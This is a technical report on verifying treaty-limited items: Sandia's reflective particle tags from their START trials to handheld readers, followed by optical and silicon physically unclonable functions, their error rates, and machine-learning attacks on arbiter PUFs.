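Micaceous hematite is an iron oxide that forms thin, shiny, mica-like flakes. Sandia crushed it and mixed it into a clear acrylic. To make a tag, an operator daubs the mixture onto a cleaned and marked patch of the missile, partly hardens it under a portable ultraviolet lamp, adds a clear overcoat and finishes the curing. The START version was a strip less than 3 inches long and three-quarters of an inch wide, with three alignment marks called fiducials.

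In *Automated Reflective Particle Tag System for Physical Authentication*, Merkle, Horak and colleagues give the historical recipe as 72% hematite by weight. When they needed a new supply, they bought ore from the same deposit and had it ground to match. Their flakes averaged 177 micrometres across, about twice the width of a human hair, and varied widely in size. Tolk preferred hematite to aluminised plastic because hematite flakes have irregular shapes and lie at more random angles.

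Each flake acts as a tiny mirror. It looks bright only if it reflects light from the lamp into the camera. Tilting a mirror by 1 degree swings the reflected beam by 2 degrees. Switching to a lamp in a different position makes most of the bright flakes go dark and others light up. Merkle and colleagues had found in earlier work that two images of one tag under different lamps differ as much as images of two different tags under the same lamp.

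Each extra lamp therefore gives the Inspector another pattern to check. The counterfeiter has to produce them all with a single set of flakes, each in the right place and at the right tilt. A photograph of the tag might match under one lamp but would fail under the next.

The resin also serves as the glue, because the Host could dissolve a separate layer of glue and lift the pattern off whole. Tolk wanted the resin to grip the surface so firmly that the tag would break into small pieces if anyone tried to peel it off. The identifier consists of the flakes' positions and tilts relative to each other, so the fragments would no longer match the reference. Tolk considered this almost as secure against transfer as a pattern in the item's own material. The resin must also be viscous enough when wet to hold the flakes in place, and stable enough when cured that they never shift.

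Hill and colleagues pulled tags straight off their surfaces and found that the tags tended to break up well before they detached. Merkle and colleagues later tested a two-part epoxy that needs no ultraviolet lamp. Their samples usually broke inside the epoxy too, but on painted steel at −50°C the paint failed first. This is a risk for tags on painted missiles, because a Host might be able to transfer a tag that comes off in one piece with the paint behind it.

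### Comparing two readings

The START reader had 20 small lamps around a video camera and took one picture per lamp, each 484 by 512 pixels. Tolk wrote that a reader generally had to return to within about a millimetre of its earlier position, or the pattern of reflections would change significantly.

The software first removes the background by keeping only the brightest 1% of pixels in each picture, about 2,500 of them. The remaining bright spots come almost entirely from the flakes, and the stored data shrink by more than 90%.

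Next, the software aligns the new picture with the reference picture taken under the same lamp at enrolment. It first uses white squares in the fiducials to bring the two within about a pixel of each other. It then shifts the new picture by one pixel in each of eight directions, rotates it slightly both ways, and keeps the position with the best score.

To calculate the score, the software treats each picture as a list of brightness values, one for each pixel in the area that both pictures cover. If A is the reference and B the new picture,

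score = 100 × Σ AᵢBᵢ / √(Σ Aᵢ² × Σ Bᵢ²).

The score is 100 times the cosine of the angle between the two lists of pixel brightnesses, treated as vectors. Identical pictures score 100, and pictures with no bright pixels in common score 0. Making every pixel brighter by the same factor leaves the score unchanged, so a fading lamp has little effect on it.

Tolk described another method, which Sandia used because it was slightly easier to program. The software subtracts one picture from the other, squares the differences and adds them up. It then compares this difference energy with the energy of the two original pictures. The two methods are closely related, because

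Σ(Aᵢ − Bᵢ)² = ΣAᵢ² + ΣBᵢ² − 2ΣAᵢBᵢ.

If both pictures have the same total energy, the energy of the difference picture divided by their combined energy equals 1 minus the cosine. At the threshold of 20.6 that Hill and colleagues derived, the difference picture contains 79% of the combined energy.

One alignment mark gives 20 scores, one per lamp. The software takes their median and accepts the tag if the median reaches the threshold.

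### How much a forger has to get right

These rules allow a rough estimate of how good a copy would have to be. Suppose both pictures contain 2,500 bright pixels, all equally bright. The score is then the percentage of bright pixels that coincide. Two unrelated tags would share about 1% of their bright pixels by chance and score about 1. A copy would need 515 matching bright pixels to score 20.6.

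A forgery wouldn't have to match under every lamp, either. If 11 of the 20 pictures reach the threshold, so does the median. A forger could therefore pass by getting about a fifth of the bright pixels right in just over half of the pictures. By this estimate, positioning a few hundred reflectors very accurately might be enough to pass the software's check, rather than the thousands Tolk argued a counterfeiter would need. That would still be difficult, because the same flakes have to produce the right patterns under 11 different lamps. An inspector could make it harder by requiring a minimum score for every lamp or by reading all three alignment marks.

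The test that Bauder proposed for banknotes in 1983 tolerated even more missing detail. The National Research Council describes it as laying two transparencies over each other. Each has n locations, and a share p of them are clear. When two transparencies of the same pattern line up, about np clear spots coincide. When they are out of line, or show different patterns, only about np² coincide. The ratio is

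np / np² = 1/p.

If 1% of 250,000 locations are clear, 2,500 spots coincide in the first case and 25 in the second, a ratio of 100. If wear destroys a share k of the spots on one transparency, both counts are multiplied by 1 − k, so the expected ratio stays the same. This is useful for worn banknotes, but it would also help a forger, because a copy with only a tenth of the spots, all in the right places, would have the same expected ratio as a perfect copy, though with more random variation.

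Software also cannot determine where the light comes from. A hologram or a small display might produce the right bright spots without containing any hematite. Tolk therefore wanted the Inspector to use a hand-held microscope to check that the reflectors have the right size and shape, appear to be the right material, and are the source of the reflections. Tolk expected that if the treaty allowed inspectors to remove a few tags at random and analyse them at home, the threat of that analysis would deter most attacks.

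### Field trials and an order to stop

The tag was still a laboratory prototype when American officials demonstrated it to the Soviet delegation in 1989. That September, the Defense Nuclear Agency hired BDM, the company that produced Hill and colleagues' report, to help Sandia turn the tag into equipment that inspectors could use outdoors. BDM spent about $1.7 million on this work, and the programme ended with ten industrial prototypes.

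The main trial took place in Albuquerque from 1 to 7 November 1990. Operators made tags on samples of missile material and read them on a workbench, then read tags on mock-ups of weapons in sunlight, indoors, in the dark and in the cold. According to Hill and colleagues, the operators found the system easy to use, and the predicted false-acceptance rate was 2 in 100 million. But the false-rejection rate was high, especially in extreme cold, and bright sunlight spoiled some images.

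Scores were also generally higher when the same set of equipment was used for both the reference reading and the later one. This is a problem for a treaty that lasts many years, because an inspector can't expect to read every tag with the set used to enroll it.

At −20°F the batteries ran out before the reader had warmed up. Modified batteries also drained quickly, so the planners gave up on batteries and decided to seek a treaty provision requiring the inspected side to supply the electricity. This would have given the inspected side another excuse for delay, since a power cut could stop an inspection.

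In separate environmental tests, tags on composite materials had no significant problems. Tags on aluminium and steel lost more than 15 points in the salt fog and fungus tests because the metal around them corroded. Hill and colleagues concluded that tags on these metals would need a protective cover in humid conditions.

On 18 April 1991, while BDM and Sandia were correcting the faults in two of the sets, the office of the Pentagon's acquisition chief ordered an end to further development. Follow-up tests were due to begin four days later. The technicians finished the modifications already in progress. That autumn, while developing a new reader, BDM took more readings, which produced the threshold of 20.6.

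Sandia meanwhile developed an improved tag, RPT-2, which was simpler to apply, cured faster, reflected more brightly and was harder to tamper with. BDM's new reader, the universal videographic reader, could read this tag and several kinds of seal. Its computer could stay in a vehicle up to 150 feet away, connected by an optical cable. As with the original reader, both error rates had to stay below one in a million.

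BDM tested the tag and the reader together in April 1992. Other agencies couldn't send anyone, so eight BDM employees who had not worked on the reader acted as the inspectors. They concluded that RPT-2 was better than the original. The Defense Nuclear Agency then archived the ten original sets with their software and documents. Hill and colleagues estimated that finishing the industrial version would take about six months if anyone wanted it.

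### Why START did without the tag

The April 1991 order came about three months before the two presidents signed START. Hill and colleagues record the order without giving a reason, but other parts of their account suggest possible reasons.

The Joint Chiefs of Staff thought the tag was intrusive because inspectors had to fix it to the missile itself. In early 1990 they favoured STAR, a Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory seal that looped a bundle of optical fibres around the item. Random leakage of light between the fibres served as its fingerprint. Their preference weakened after meetings in May and June showed that it was risky to rely on the seal being ready soon. The prototype that BDM tested later that year broke down, and the Department of Energy returned the seal to the research stage in June 1991.

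The negotiators also hadn't decided which items inspectors would tag or where on each item the tag would go. Hill and colleagues complained that engineers therefore had to design for every possible environment, which made development expensive.

A security failure is a less likely explanation. The Pentagon kept funding new loop seals that used hematite flakes as their fingerprint, and a device to read them. It would have had little reason to do so if someone had just shown how to copy the flakes.

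In June 1991 BDM compared four systems for a missile in a canister with an inspection porthole. It ranked its own two loop seals first and second, the particle tag third and the ultrasonic tag fourth. Of the 12 experts who weighted the criteria, 11 worked for BDM. The ranking is sometimes relevant to claims that better tags existed, but it can't explain the order, which came two months earlier.

Unlike the tag, the treaty's production numbers, which the Host itself applied, required no foreign material on the missile and no reader. But they lacked the protection against copying that the tag had been developed to provide.

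### The 1,543 readings of 2010

Sandia returned to the tag when cheaper cameras and computers made it possible to automate the reading. In the 2010 prototype that Merkle and colleagues describe, a laptop controls the lamps and the camera, reads a label on the tag and finds the matching reference image. The operator lines up marks on the screen and clicks a few buttons.

The team made 1,543 readings of three tags, removing and repositioning the camera each time. The system completed 86% of them, or about 1,327, and every completed reading matched its reference. In 73% of the failures the software could not read the printed label, and in most of the others it failed to capture an image, so most failures did not involve the flakes. Merkle and colleagues proposed switching the label to a bar code.

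This is good evidence that an operator can return a camera to the same position accurately enough, but it doesn't show that the false-rejection rate is below one in a million. Having no false rejections in 1,327 independent readings gives 95% confidence only that the true rate is below about 1 in 440. Confirming a rate of one in a million in the same way would take about three million readings without a false rejection. The three tags also cannot represent the range of surfaces, temperatures and years of wear that a treaty would involve.

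The trials did not test resistance to forgery, because the team compared only genuine tags with their own references. The prototype used only two lamps, which would make forgery much easier than with the 20 lamps used in 1990. Merkle and colleagues chose two for simplicity and said that a field system would need more to make duplication harder. They also noted that the older resin had undergone extensive security evaluation and that the new epoxy would need its own.

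They were investigating additional hidden security features in the resin as well, which could bring back the Host's objection to secret features.

### A handheld reader that tolerates misalignment

By 2013 the standard reader had four lamps and locked onto a frame around the tag. The frame kept out daylight and fixed the camera's position, but it didn't fit curved surfaces, and some Hosts may not want an inspector's equipment to touch the item. Smartt, Sinclair and colleagues describe a handheld alternative in *Development of a Non-contact Reader System for Reflective Particle Tags*.

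Because a person cannot hold a camera perfectly still, the team expected tilts of 1 or 2 degrees. With the old reader's narrow beams, such a tilt would send the reflections past the lens. The new design used much wider beams, which lit the tag from up to 20 degrees on either side of the centre, so a flake that shines when the reader is straight still shines when the reader is slightly tilted.

However, the reader can't distinguish a crooked camera from a crooked flake. If a forger sets a flake at slightly the wrong tilt, the wide beam will probably still light it up. By simple geometry, ignoring refraction at the resin's surface, a beam that spreads 20 degrees to each side can make a flake shine even if its tilt is off by up to 10 degrees. Smartt and colleagues acknowledged that the older reader could detect smaller orientation errors in a counterfeit.

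The 1987 banknote demonstration involved a similar compromise. Its designers sorted the features into cells larger than the expected alignment error, which made the reading more tolerant of misalignment but left fewer distinct features to check.

Smartt and colleagues proposed to make up for the loss by measuring each flake in more detail. Their camera resolved about 10 micrometres, so a flake 80 micrometres wide covered some 64 pixels, enough to record its outline. A forger would then have to match the flakes' irregular shapes as well as their positions. The camera would also focus at seven depths, 80 micrometres apart, which would help with curved tags and might reveal the flakes' relief. At each depth, it would photograph the tag in red, green and blue light from six directions, and it could take all 126 pictures in about a second.

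Smartt, Sinclair and colleagues also coated crushed glass with thin layers that reflect red, green and blue in different proportions from one particle to the next, so a copy would have to reproduce the colour of each particle too. In *Passive Optical Tag for Complex Geometric Applications with Non-Contact Reader*, they report that they had not yet tested these particles.

A year later, *Status of Non-Contact Handheld Imager for Reflective Particle Tags* (Smartt, 2014) reported that the handheld reader scored three times as high as the contact reader on a "security figure of merit". The slides don't define this figure or show the calculation, so it is unclear whether it measures the effort of making a copy or just the amount of data in the pictures. Tests of how hand movement affects the readings were still to come. If movement blurred the readings, the software would have to accept greater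 differences in shape, which would reduce the calculated advantage.

### The public evidence on copying

Sandia's claim rests mainly on Tolk's 1992 statement that nobody had demonstrated a practical process for copying a properly designed tag. Tolk added that the technology had undergone extensive adversarial analysis, in which specialists attack a device to find its weaknesses. The National Research Council wrote that researchers had devoted substantial effort to making sure nobody could counterfeit the patterns.

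Neither Tolk nor the Council's appendix on random patterns describes an actual attempt to copy a tag. Neither source reports who tried, what equipment they used, how much time they had or what scores their copies reached. Tolk's statement would be true whether a well-funded team had tried for years and failed or nobody had made a serious attempt. Because of the words "practical" and "properly designed", it could also be true if someone had made copies that were too expensive or had copied a poorly designed tag.

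Hill and colleagues describe in some detail an attack on a different device, one of BDM's loop seals, whose ends were embedded in a block of epoxy and reflective particles. The Idaho National Engineering Laboratory tried to defeat the seal but could not open it undetected, and inspectors found every attack within five minutes. This shows that the loop revealed tampering, but it gives little evidence of whether someone could build a second block with the same pattern of flakes. Argonne, by contrast, published the scores of its own copied surfaces.

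Sandia may have kept its results secret for good reason, because a detailed account of failed attacks would help the next attacker. The lack of published tests therefore doesn't show that the tag is weak. But a government that didn't take part in Sandia's analysis has little basis for trusting the tag until it has tried to copy one itself. *Non-Contact Handheld Reader for Reflective Particle Tags* (Smartt, Sinclair and Sweatt, 2014) calls the system "hard-to-counterfeit", which is easier to defend than the "virtually impossible" of 1989.

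The claim is also old, and forgers' tools have improved since. A Host that keeps a tagged missile for years can photograph the tag under as many lamps as it likes and work out the position and tilt of each flake. The handheld reader shows that a fairly ordinary camera can also record the outlines. The main obstacle is therefore probably building thousands of small mirrors at chosen positions and angles inside clear plastic, rather than measuring the pattern.

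Three-dimensional printing is the obvious technology to try. Coin World's *Researchers in Germany testing new deterrence* (2017) reports that the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology and the optics company Zeiss were developing printed fluorescent microstructures as a security feature for documents. By Bauder's reasoning, someone with the same printer could duplicate a designed structure like this. For particle tags, it matters more that printers can now place material in three dimensions on a microscopic scale.

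That still falls short of forging a tag. A fluorescent structure glows in many directions, whereas a hematite flake is bright only from certain angles. A forger would have to add flat reflective facets at the right tilts and make them look like crushed ore under an inspector's microscope.

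## Optical tokens and silicon identifiers, 2000 to 2010

The START reader for reflective particle tags had only 20 lamps, so a Host could photograph all 20 patterns. Around 2000, researchers began to design random objects with so many readings that nobody could easily record them all. At enrolment the Inspector records a small random selection and keeps it secret. At each later check the Inspector asks for one reading from that list, and the Host doesn't know in advance which one.

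Computer scientists call the query a challenge and the answer a response. The term physically unclonable function (PUF) covers both these objects and chips, although the first examples had other names.

### Laser light through glass spheres

Pappu's *Physical One-Way Functions* describes an optical token of this kind, which a team at the MIT Media Laboratory presented in 2002. Pappu's first example of a use was arms control, for which he gave a list of requirements from Fetter and Garwin. The reading procedure also had to work without secrets, because the treaty would fully describe it.

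The token is a piece of clear epoxy 10 millimetres square and 2.5 millimetres thick, filled with glass spheres 0.5 to 0.8 millimetres across. The materials cost about a cent. Red laser light enters one face and scatters from sphere to sphere, changing direction about every 0.1 millimetres. Light that moves at random in steps of length l needs about (L/l)² steps to cross a thickness L, so it takes about (2.5/0.1)², or 625, steps to cross the token.

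A camera on the far side records light that has taken many paths of different lengths. The image is bright where the waves reinforce each other and dark where they cancel, which produces a grainy pattern called speckle. Changing the length of one path by half a wavelength, about 0.3 micrometres, is enough to make waves that reinforced each other cancel instead. Small changes in the spheres' positions or the beam's angle therefore produce a completely different pattern.

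This sensitivity also makes it hard to get the same reading twice. Pappu used a filter that ignores pixel noise and overall brightness and reduces each image to 2,400 bits. The team read four tokens at 144 beam settings each, which gave 576 bit strings. Two unrelated strings differed in 50% of their bits on average, as random strings would. When the team read a token again at the same setting after routine handling, 25% of the bits had changed.

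Pappu set the threshold at 41%, or 984 differing bits, where the curves for genuine and unrelated readings cross. This threshold rejects about 1% of genuine readings, and the spread of the unrelated readings implies a false-acceptance rate of about 0.3%. Both rates are thousands of times higher than the one in a million that the START planners wanted. Reading the token at two angles with the same threshold lowers the false-acceptance rate to about 1 in 18,000.

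The spread also shows how much independent information a reading contains. If two strings consist of n independent coin flips, the fraction of bits that differ has a variance of 0.25/n. The measured variance was 0.00107, so

n = 0.25 / 0.00107 ≈ 233.

Neighbouring parts of the image are correlated, so the 2,400 bits vary about as much as 233 independent bits would. That still allows 2^233, or about 10^70, different strings.

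Pappu put the chance of guessing an acceptable response at 1 in 2^137, which is far too low. That is the chance of getting one particular 59% of the 233 bits right, but a response passes if any 59% of them match, and an unrelated token matches about half. A forger who submits a reading from any other token of the same make would pass about once in 300 attempts, so the Inspector needs to ask for several readings.

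### How long it takes to record every answer

Moving the beam by 60 micrometres, or turning it by 0.0017 radians, gives an unrelated pattern. The token's face has room for about 27,800 such positions. A range of 90 degrees in each of two directions gives (1.57/0.0017)², or about 854,000, distinguishable angles. Multiplying positions by angles gives about 24 billion challenges.

A complete table of responses, at 2,400 bits each, would take up about 7 terabytes, which now fits on one hard disk. Pappu estimated 32 terabytes, apparently by counting bits as bytes. Collecting the table is harder and would take about seven and a half years at Pappu's rate of 10 milliseconds per reading. But a Host may hold a tagged missile for longer than that, and a faster camera would reduce the time.

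A forger could also measure the whole token and simulate its responses. Pappu estimated that this would take on the order of 10^26 steps. A computer that performs 10^18 steps a second, as the fastest machines now do, would need about three years.

A table or a simulation is useful to a Host only if the Host controls the reader. If the Inspector shines a laser through the token and records the speckle with a trusted camera, the Host has to put something in the beam that scatters light in the right way. A hologram can't store billions of images without mixing them up. A physical copy would need its glass and epoxy positioned to within less than a micrometre throughout a block several millimetres across. The token is much harder to counterfeit when the Inspector brings the equipment than when the Host's own terminal sends back the bits.

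### From tokens to chips

Companies that wanted to identify processors had a different problem with the optical token. Herder, Yu and colleagues point out in *Physical Unclonable Functions and Applications* that someone could detach it from one processor and connect it to another, which would then pass as the first. The companies therefore wanted the random object to be part of the chip. Optical designs have since moved onto chips too, and *Physically Unclonable Functions for Secure IoT Authentication and Hardware-Anchored AI Model Integrity* (Taghi Zadeh and Ahmadi, 2026) lists one that uses arrays of thin-film lithium niobate.

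In *Silicon Physical Random Functions* (2002), Gassend, Clarke and colleagues found enough randomness in ordinary electronics to identify individual chips. A factory makes every chip of a given design from the same masks, but the sizes of the wires and the number of impurity atoms in each transistor still vary slightly. As a result, a signal may take 5% longer to pass through a component on one chip than through the same component on another.

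They defined a PUF by two properties. The device must respond quickly, and an attacker who has recorded a feasible number of responses but no longer has the device must be unable to predict the response to a new random challenge. They called a PUF "manufacturer resistant" if even its maker cannot produce two alike. This would matter in a treaty because neither side would have to trust the factory not to make duplicates.

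To measure the delays, Gassend and colleagues used field-programmable gate arrays (FPGAs), chips whose circuits the user configures after manufacture. They loaded each chip with the same design, in which a signal circulated continuously through loops of components and a counter recorded how many times it went round in about 20 milliseconds.

Warming a chip from 25 to 50°C changed the frequency of a loop by about 5%, enough to hide the differences between chips, which were 0.5 to 3%. Because heat slows all the loops on a chip by nearly the same proportion, dividing the frequency of one loop by that of another reduced the effect of temperature to 0.01%. Repeated measurements differed by only 0.003%.

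Gassend and colleagues estimated that each measurement gave 3.3 bits of identifying information, so ten loops could distinguish ten billion chips. Ten loops do give about ten billion possible results, but different chips can produce the same one by chance. If all results are equally likely, at least one match is more likely than not among about 120,000 chips. A few more loops would solve this. However, the published histograms compared only four chips, so the estimate relied heavily on assuming that other chips would vary in the same way.

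### The arbiter PUF

Counting oscillations is slow. Lim (2004), in *Extracting Secret Keys from Integrated Circuits*, tested a faster circuit in which two signals race each other. Each of its 64 stages has a top and bottom input and a top and bottom output. One bit of the challenge controls each stage. If the bit is 0, the two signals go straight through, and if it is 1, they swap places. At the end, a small circuit called an arbiter outputs 1 if the top signal arrives first and 0 otherwise. One race takes 50 nanoseconds.

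The designer makes the two paths as similar as possible, so that manufacturing differences determine which signal arrives first. Heat slows both signals but usually doesn't change their order.

An additive delay model describes the race by assuming that the delay of a path is the sum of the delays of its parts. Let Dᵢ be the arrival time of the top signal minus that of the bottom signal after stage i, with D₀ = 0. If the signals go straight through stage i, the stage adds a small difference aᵢ:

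Dᵢ = Dᵢ₋₁ + aᵢ.

If they cross, the earlier difference changes sign, and the stage adds a different amount bᵢ, because the signals have used different wires:

Dᵢ = −Dᵢ₋₁ + bᵢ.

Writing cᵢ = 1 for a straight stage and cᵢ = −1 for a crossed one combines the two cases:

Dᵢ = cᵢDᵢ₋₁ + αᵢcᵢ + βᵢ, where αᵢ = (aᵢ − bᵢ)/2 and βᵢ = (aᵢ + bᵢ)/2.

Applying this formula to one stage after another gives, for two stages,

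D₂ = α₁c₁c₂ + (β₁ + α₂)c₂ + β₂,

and for n stages

Dₙ = w₀P₀ + w₁P₁ + … + wₙPₙ.

Here Pₖ is the product of all the c values after stage k, and Pₙ = 1. The weights w depend only on the chip, with w₀ = α₁, wₙ = βₙ, and wₖ = βₖ + αₖ₊₁ for those in between. The challenge determines the P values, and the response depends only on whether the sum is negative.

For example, suppose that a chip has two stages, with a₁ = 3, b₁ = −1, a₂ = −2 and b₂ = 4 picoseconds.

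| Stage 1 | Stage 2 | D₂ in picoseconds | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight | Straight | 3 − 2 = 1 | 0 |
| Straight | Crossed | −3 + 4 = 1 | 0 |
| Crossed | Straight | −1 − 2 = −3 | 1 |
| Crossed | Crossed | 1 + 4 = 5 | 0 |

The weights 2, −2 and 1 reproduce all four results. With 64 stages there are 2^64 challenges, and trying them all at 50 nanoseconds each would take about 29,000 years. But just 65 weights determine every response, so modelling attacks estimate the weights from a sample of recorded responses.

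Lim measured 37 chips. On average, a pair of chips gave different responses to 23% of challenges. A single chip changed 0.7% of its responses when Lim repeated the challenges under the same conditions. This rose to 4.8% when the chip was heated from 27 to 70°C, and to 3.7% when the supply voltage changed by 2%. Most errors occur when the two signals racing through the chip arrive at almost the same time.

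Two chips would ideally give different responses to 50% of challenges. Because the paths in Lim's design were not perfectly symmetrical, many challenges produced the same winner on most chips. The arbiter was also so biased toward 0 that only a tenth of the responses were 1. Lim corrected this bias by fixing 12 of the 64 challenge bits, which left 2^52 challenges.

Herder and colleagues report results from an arbiter PUF in a radio-frequency identification chip. Since each race yields only one bit, the chip expands a 64-bit challenge into a series of different challenges, runs one race for each, and scrambles the output. Its 256-bit responses differed in about 50% of their bits between chips and about 10% between readings of the same chip.

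### The ring-oscillator PUF

In 2007, Suh and Devadas published a design that again used circulating signals, but compared the frequencies of two ring oscillators. A ring oscillator is a closed loop with an odd number of inverters, components that turn a 1 into a 0 and a 0 into a 1. Because the number is odd, a signal is reversed after each trip round the loop, so the loop never settles. Its frequency depends on the total delay of the components. The circuit counts the oscillations of two identically designed rings over the same period and outputs 1 or 0 depending on which is faster.

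A chip with N rings has N(N − 1)/2 possible pairs, but it doesn't yield that many independent bits. If ring A is faster than B, and B is faster than C, then A must be faster than C. Together, the comparisons reveal only the order of the rings from fastest to slowest. There are N! possible orders, so the PUF can supply at most log₂(N!) bits. Eight rings form 28 pairs but can give at most about 15 independent bits.

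Suh and Devadas accepted far fewer bits in exchange for reliability. To produce one bit, they compared only the fastest and slowest rings in each group of eight, according to Yin, Qu and Zhou's *Design and Implementation of a Group-based RO PUF*. Noise rarely reverses the order of two rings whose speeds differ this much. The chip has to store which two rings to compare, but this information need not be secret as long as it doesn't include which one is faster.

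In later measurements of a ring-oscillator design on 125 FPGAs, responses differed by 47% on average between chips and by 0.9% between repeated readings under normal conditions. The gap between these figures is much larger than the one Lim had found with the arbiter. However, the ring-oscillator design is slower and takes up more space, because each ring must run long enough to accumulate a count and provides only a small part of a response.

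### The state of memory cells at power-up

Static random-access memory (SRAM) is the fast memory found in most processors. Each cell stores one bit in two inverters, with the output of each connected to the input of the other. If one output is 1, it forces the other to be 0, which keeps the first at 1. The reverse arrangement is equally stable.

When the power comes on, nothing has yet been written to the cell. Perfectly matched inverters would be balanced between the two states, but in practice one starts to conduct at a slightly lower voltage than the other. Most cells therefore settle into the same state at each power-up, and that state varies randomly from cell to cell. Software can read the pattern without a special circuit if it does so before anything else uses the memory.

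Guajardo and colleagues demonstrated the method in 2007 with the memory in FPGAs. About 4% of the start-up bits changed over time. At temperatures from −20 to 80°C, up to 12% differed from a reading taken at 20°C.

Holcomb and colleagues tested SRAM power-up patterns as fingerprints on ordinary microcontrollers and identification chips. Herder and colleagues report that about 5% of the bits changed between 0 and 50°C, and that the cells clearly favoured 1, which makes the pattern easier to guess. The 4,096 bits of a 512-byte block had a min-entropy of about 200 bits, meaning that an opponent's best guess at the whole pattern would have about a 1 in 2^200 chance of being right. That was still more than enough for the 128 bits into which the researchers condensed the block.

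Ageing can also change the pattern. If a cell stores a 0 for about ten days, its transistors change slightly and it becomes more likely to start as a 1. Always keeping the same data in the same place therefore gradually weakens a processor's fingerprint, which would be a problem for an identifier that has to last as long as a treaty.

### Weak and strong PUFs

The number of available challenges determines how an Inspector can use a PUF. A weak PUF has few, sometimes just one. The SRAM PUF is the extreme case, because its only challenge is switching on the power. Taghi Zadeh and Ahmadi treat each memory address as a separate challenge, but this makes little practical difference, since the number of responses grows only in proportion to the size of the memory. The ring-oscillator PUF is also weak.

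A strong PUF must have too many challenges for anyone to record all the responses in a reasonable time, and the recorded responses must not help anyone predict the rest. The optical token and the arbiter PUF were both designed as strong PUFs. The additive delay model shows why having many challenges is not enough to make the responses unpredictable.

With a strong PUF, the Inspector collects challenge-response pairs at enrolment, keeps them secret and uses each pair only once, so that the Host cannot replay a recorded response. One check a day for 15 years requires about 5,500 pairs, which take up only about 220 kilobytes with 64-bit challenges and 256-bit responses. If the pairs run out, the Inspector needs another trusted session with the chip, because the Host could record any new pairs that passed through its own equipment.

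A weak PUF cannot work this way, since the first check would reveal its only response. Instead, the chip derives a secret key from the response and does not send it out during a check. The Inspector sends a fresh random number, and the chip combines it with the key in a cryptographic calculation. The Inspector checks the result using a copy of the key made at enrolment. The calculation allows a huge number of different queries, even though the PUF itself has only one response.

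### From noisy bits to a stable key

A cryptographic calculation gives a completely different result if even one bit of the key is wrong, so a reading with 5% noise cannot serve as a key by itself. Engineers correct the errors with helper data, which they compute at enrolment and store openly.

The simplest method repeats each key bit. Suppose five memory cells start as 10110 at enrolment and the key bit is 1. The enrolment software writes the key bit five times, as 11111, and compares it with the cells. It records a 1 wherever the two differ and a 0 elsewhere, which gives the helper data 01001. Later the third cell starts as 0 instead of 1, so the chip reads 10010. The chip flips the bits that the helper data mark with a 1, gets 11011, and takes the majority value, 1, which is the correct key bit.

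Someone who sees the helper data knows that the cells started as either 10110 or its opposite, 01001, but not which, so five random bits have produced one secret bit. The helper data reveal more if the cells are more likely to start as 1. If each cell has a 70% chance of doing so, 10110 is more likely than 01001 because it has three 1s rather than two, and an opponent can guess the key bit correctly 70% of the time.

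More efficient codes use the same idea. Herder and colleagues describe one that takes 255 bits from the PUF and corrects up to 30 errors. Its 192 bits of helper data are public, which leaves at most 63 secret bits per block, so a 128-bit key needs three blocks. With 6% noise, a block averages about 15 errors and exceeds 30 in about one of every 6,000 readings, but with 10% noise it exceeds 30 in about one of every seven.

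Designers can do better by recording how reliable each cell is. Herder and colleagues cite a scheme by Maes and colleagues that measures every SRAM cell 10 to 100 times at enrolment and gives less weight to the unreliable ones. The scheme turned 1,536 bits with an average error rate of 15% into a 128-bit key, with a failure rate of about one in a million.

Once the chip has reconstructed the key, a weak PUF protects it much as other key storage does. During use, the key is in ordinary memory and passes through ordinary cryptographic hardware, where an attacker may be able to read it or infer it from power consumption. Xin, Kaps and Gaj (2011), in *A Configurable Ring-Oscillator-Based PUF for Xilinx FPGAs*, describe a PUF as creating a secret that can never leave the chip, but whether the secret stays there depends on the surrounding circuits.

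The PUF has an advantage when the chip is off, because permanent memory holds no key to extract and no battery is needed to preserve one. But if a Host obtains the key even once, it can load it into any number of other devices without reproducing any of the chip's random transistors, whereas a forger of a particle tag has to build the flakes.

### Error rates for a 256-bit response

A strong PUF can tolerate some errors without helper data, because the Inspector can compare the response directly with the recorded one. Suppose a response has 256 bits, and each bit has a 6% chance of changing between readings and a 50% chance of differing between any two chips. The Inspector accepts a chip if at most 64 bits differ from the recorded response.

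A second reading of the genuine chip differs in about 15 bits on average, while a different chip differs in about 128. If the bits are independent, the binomial distribution gives the error rates. A false rejection requires at least 65 changed bits:

Σ C(256, k) × 0.06ᵏ × 0.94²⁵⁶⁻ᵏ, for k from 65 to 256, ≈ 2 × 10⁻²³.

A false acceptance requires a different chip to disagree on no more than 64 bits:

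Σ C(256, k) × 0.5²⁵⁶, for k from 0 to 64, ≈ 2.4 × 10⁻¹⁶.

Here C(256, k) is the number of ways to choose which k bits differ. Both rates are far below one in a million, but they depend strongly on the assumptions. If heat and ageing raise the noise to 15%, false rejections rise to about 1 in 100,000. If the bits are correlated and carry as much information as 64 independent ones, with the threshold still at a quarter of the bits, the false-acceptance rate rises to about 1 in 26,000. If two chips differ on only 23% of bits, as in Lim's tests, a test with this threshold would accept the wrong chip about 80% of the time.

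As with the particle tag, these rates measure only accidental mix-ups, not whether a Host can produce the right response without the enrolled chip. A program that predicted each bit with 80% accuracy would get about 51 of the 256 bits wrong and pass about 98% of the time.

### Who takes the reading

An Inspector can bring a camera and lamps to read a particle tag, or look at its flakes through a microscope, and can bring a laser to read Pappu's token. A silicon PUF has no visible pattern. The differences between its transistors are inside the chip, and the chip's own circuits measure them and convert them into bits.

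This arrangement prevents the trick that worried Herder and colleagues, since nobody can unplug an arbiter PUF from its chip and attach it to another. But the Inspector has to rely on electronics that the Host has controlled since the last visit. The Inspector sends a challenge through a connector or a network and receives 256 bits. Those bits may come from the enrolled chip on site, from a program that predicts the chip's responses, or from the enrolled chip in another building.

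## Attacks on silicon identifiers and the designers' replies, since 2010

Since 2010, researchers have written programs that predict the responses of strong PUFs, and have read or reproduced the secrets inside weak PUFs. Designers answered most of these attacks with new circuits, but researchers then broke many of those too.

### Learning an arbiter's weights

In the additive delay model, an arbiter PUF's response is 1 if a weighted sum is negative and 0 otherwise. Every response an attacker records limits what the weights can be, so the attacker doesn't have to measure them.

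Suppose an attacker knows the responses of the two-stage chip from the earlier example to three of the four challenges, but not its weights.

| Stage 1 | Stage 2 | Response | What the attacker learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight | Straight | 0 | w₀ + w₁ + w₂ > 0 |
| Crossed | Straight | 1 | −w₀ + w₁ + w₂ < 0 |
| Straight | Crossed | 0 | −w₀ − w₁ + w₂ > 0 |

Subtracting the second line from the first shows that w₀ is positive. When both stages are crossed, the sum is w₀ − w₁ + w₂, which is larger than the third sum by 2w₀. Since the third sum is positive, this one is too, so the missing response must be 0, which is correct.

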